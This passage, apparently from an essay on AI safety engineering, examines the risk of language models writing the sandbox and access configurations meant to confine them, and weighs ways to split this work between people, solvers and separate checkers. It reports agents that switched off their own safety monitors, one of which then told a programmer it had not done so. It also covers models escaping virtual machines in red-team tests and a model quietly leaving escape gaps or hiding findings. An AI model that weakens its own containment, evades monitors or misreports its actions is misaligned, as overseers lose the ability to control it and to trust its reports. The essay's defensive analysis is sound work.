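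*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. Researchers could use the same method to measure directly how often two models leave the same opening in a sandbox configuration.

### Mistakes and deliberate weakening

A model could weaken a sandbox deliberately as well as by mistake, though none of the incidents in earlier sections shows a model doing it deliberately.

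Two cases from October 2026 are closer, though they involved monitoring rather than isolation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and may have applied that instruction too broadly. Another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

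A reviewer can seldom tell from the file why a setting is weak. An over-permissive rule looks the same whether the model wrote it by accident or on purpose, and even the "deceptive fixes" in the repair study are not known to be intentional.

A low error rate is no evidence against deliberate weakening, because error rates are informative only about mistakes. If 1% of a random sample of files have an accidental gap, about 1% of the rest probably do too. But a model deliberately leaving a way out could write every other file perfectly and put the gap where nobody was likely to look.

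Computer scientists discussed this problem long before language models existed. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, could secretly add a back door that nobody would find by reading the source code. He concluded that people cannot fully trust software they did not write, however carefully they inspect the code.

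Configurations are easier to check than most programs. An access policy is fairly short, and a solver can consider every request it might allow, so a deliberate opening is no harder to find than an accidental one. But Thompson's problem still applies to the solver, and to the firewall and kernel that enforce the rules. If the model that wrote the policy had also written the solver, a clean result would be much weaker evidence that the policy is safe. Developers can reduce this risk by using established checking and isolation software that the model did not help write.

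### People also make mistakes

One reply to the argument is that people have always misconfigured systems. Vargas and colleagues describe misconfiguration as endemic in infrastructure code, based on studies of human-written files. Shaw also points out that a flaw rate for models proves little without a human rate to compare it with. Direct comparisons have produced conflicting results about whether models or people do better, and each has serious limitations.

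This is a good reply to anyone who wants engineers to write every setting by hand. But the argument requires only that models make some mistakes, even if people make as many or more.

Using agents could also increase the number of files. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. If a laboratory had 200 files instead of 50 and the error rate stayed at 2% per file, the chance of at least one gap would rise from 64% to 98%.

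A laboratory that relies on one model may also make less varied mistakes than one that relies on many engineers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites evidence that errors cluster more tightly in model-written tests than in people's work. The difference is one of degree, since programmers working independently in Knight and Leveson's experiment also made overlapping mistakes.

### AI can check more than people can

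Models can read every file after every change, which would be too much work for any security team. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands also showed that people review poorly when they have to make many decisions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection altogether. OpenAI has used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape virtual machines and reach the internet. OpenAI could then close those routes before a less cooperative model used them.

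This reply is largely right about how many gaps review removes. The two-layer calculation shows that even a reviewer with correlated errors removes many. It is harder to know how much confidence to place in a review that finds nothing. *The End of Code Review* warns that a model may approve a change without mentioning any doubt, whereas an unsure person will usually say so. It also accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and recommends requiring agreement among several reviewers, possibly based on different models.

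More reviewers may also produce more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticize correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. With sandbox settings, a false alarm could lead someone to loosen a correct rule.

Having a model attack the isolation gives clearer results than a review. An escape proves that there is a gap, but a failed attempt shows only that this model couldn't get out in the time available.

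### A proof holds whoever wrote the file

If a solver proves that a policy allows no request outside a stated limit, the proof holds whether the policy came from a careful engineer, a careless model or a saboteur, so nobody needs to trust the author. For the settings that solvers can handle, this guards against blind spots that models share better than any second model could.

A proof covers only the stated property. If a model writes both the policy and the property to be checked, it may leave the same requirement out of both. Ron and colleagues' finding about weak specifications suggests this is a real danger.

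The proof also assumes that the rest of the system behaves as described. It would hold for a Kubernetes network policy even if no plugin enforced that policy, and it would not have prevented OpenAI's July incident, which began with a software flaw. Many parts of a sandbox, such as connections between a confined program and its host, don't consist of rules simple enough for a solver to check.

### Most findings open no way out

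Many scanner findings, such as a missing log or backup, don't let a model escape. Putting a scanner's failure rate into the 64% calculation therefore gives an alarming result that is of very little use for estimating the risk of escape.

This reply weakens the second premise more than the others do. The real rate of serious gaps could be far below 2%. But it would have to be very low to settle the matter for a large system, since even a 0.1% rate gives an 18% chance of at least one gap in 200 files.

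Scanners also miss openings, especially when the fault is a missing rule, and minor weaknesses can combine. For example, a missing log could give a model more time to look for a way out. The studies don't show whether these missed or combined weaknesses outweigh the harmless findings.

### Dividing the work

None of the replies is a reason to keep models away from configurations entirely, and none makes it safe to let them handle the whole job. Developers can divide the work in several ways:

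| Arrangement | Main benefit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts the files, and people state the properties to check | The standard comes from outside the model | Anything that people forget to state |
| A separate checker examines the files | Another chance to catch a gap | Gaps that the author and the checker both overlook |
| The system denies access by default | A forgotten permission blocks access | Unneeded permissions that somebody adds |
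| Someone tests the boundary from inside before use | Evidence about the running system | Routes that the test doesn't try |

People probably use their time best by stating the properties the configuration must have. For a training cluster, they might write that no container may connect to anything except the model server, and that no container may change its own network rules. These two sentences are much easier to get right than 50 configuration files, and they can stay the same when the files change.

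Companies often have people approve the work at the end. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found a fault in a pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer remains responsible for the decision, but has to notice anything wrong with work that already appears to function. If the properties were already written down, the engineer could check the repair against them before answering.

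The separate checker should be an ordinary program wherever one can do the job. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that software can analyze formally, so that it can determine how each new policy changes an agent's overall access. If only a model can do the checking, the results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that one from another company is likely to work better than a second copy of the model that wrote the configuration.

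Two models can also write separate allow-lists, with the system permitting only what both lists allow. An unneeded permission then takes effect only if both models make the same mistake and include it. If either model leaves out a needed permission, the system will block something it should allow, but somebody will soon notice and add the permission. The person who adds it could grant too much access.

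Default deny takes little effort and works well with the other arrangements, because people then need to justify only the exceptions. OpenAI has gone further by moving frontier training and evaluation into offline environments, which removes the long list of permitted websites, any of which could be a mistake. The remaining risk lies mostly in the services the environment must still provide.

Testing from inside is the only arrangement in the table that examines the running system, so it can reveal a plugin that enforces nothing or a setting that somebody changed by hand. The simple connection test described earlier takes little enough time and compute to run after every change, including repairs by agents. A capable model can search more widely but takes more of both. Using the model that the sandbox will confine as the only tester is risky, since it might not report everything it finds.

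OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It could include the record of authorship and permitted connections that the 2026 incident reports lack, the properties a solver checked, and the results of the test from inside the sandbox.
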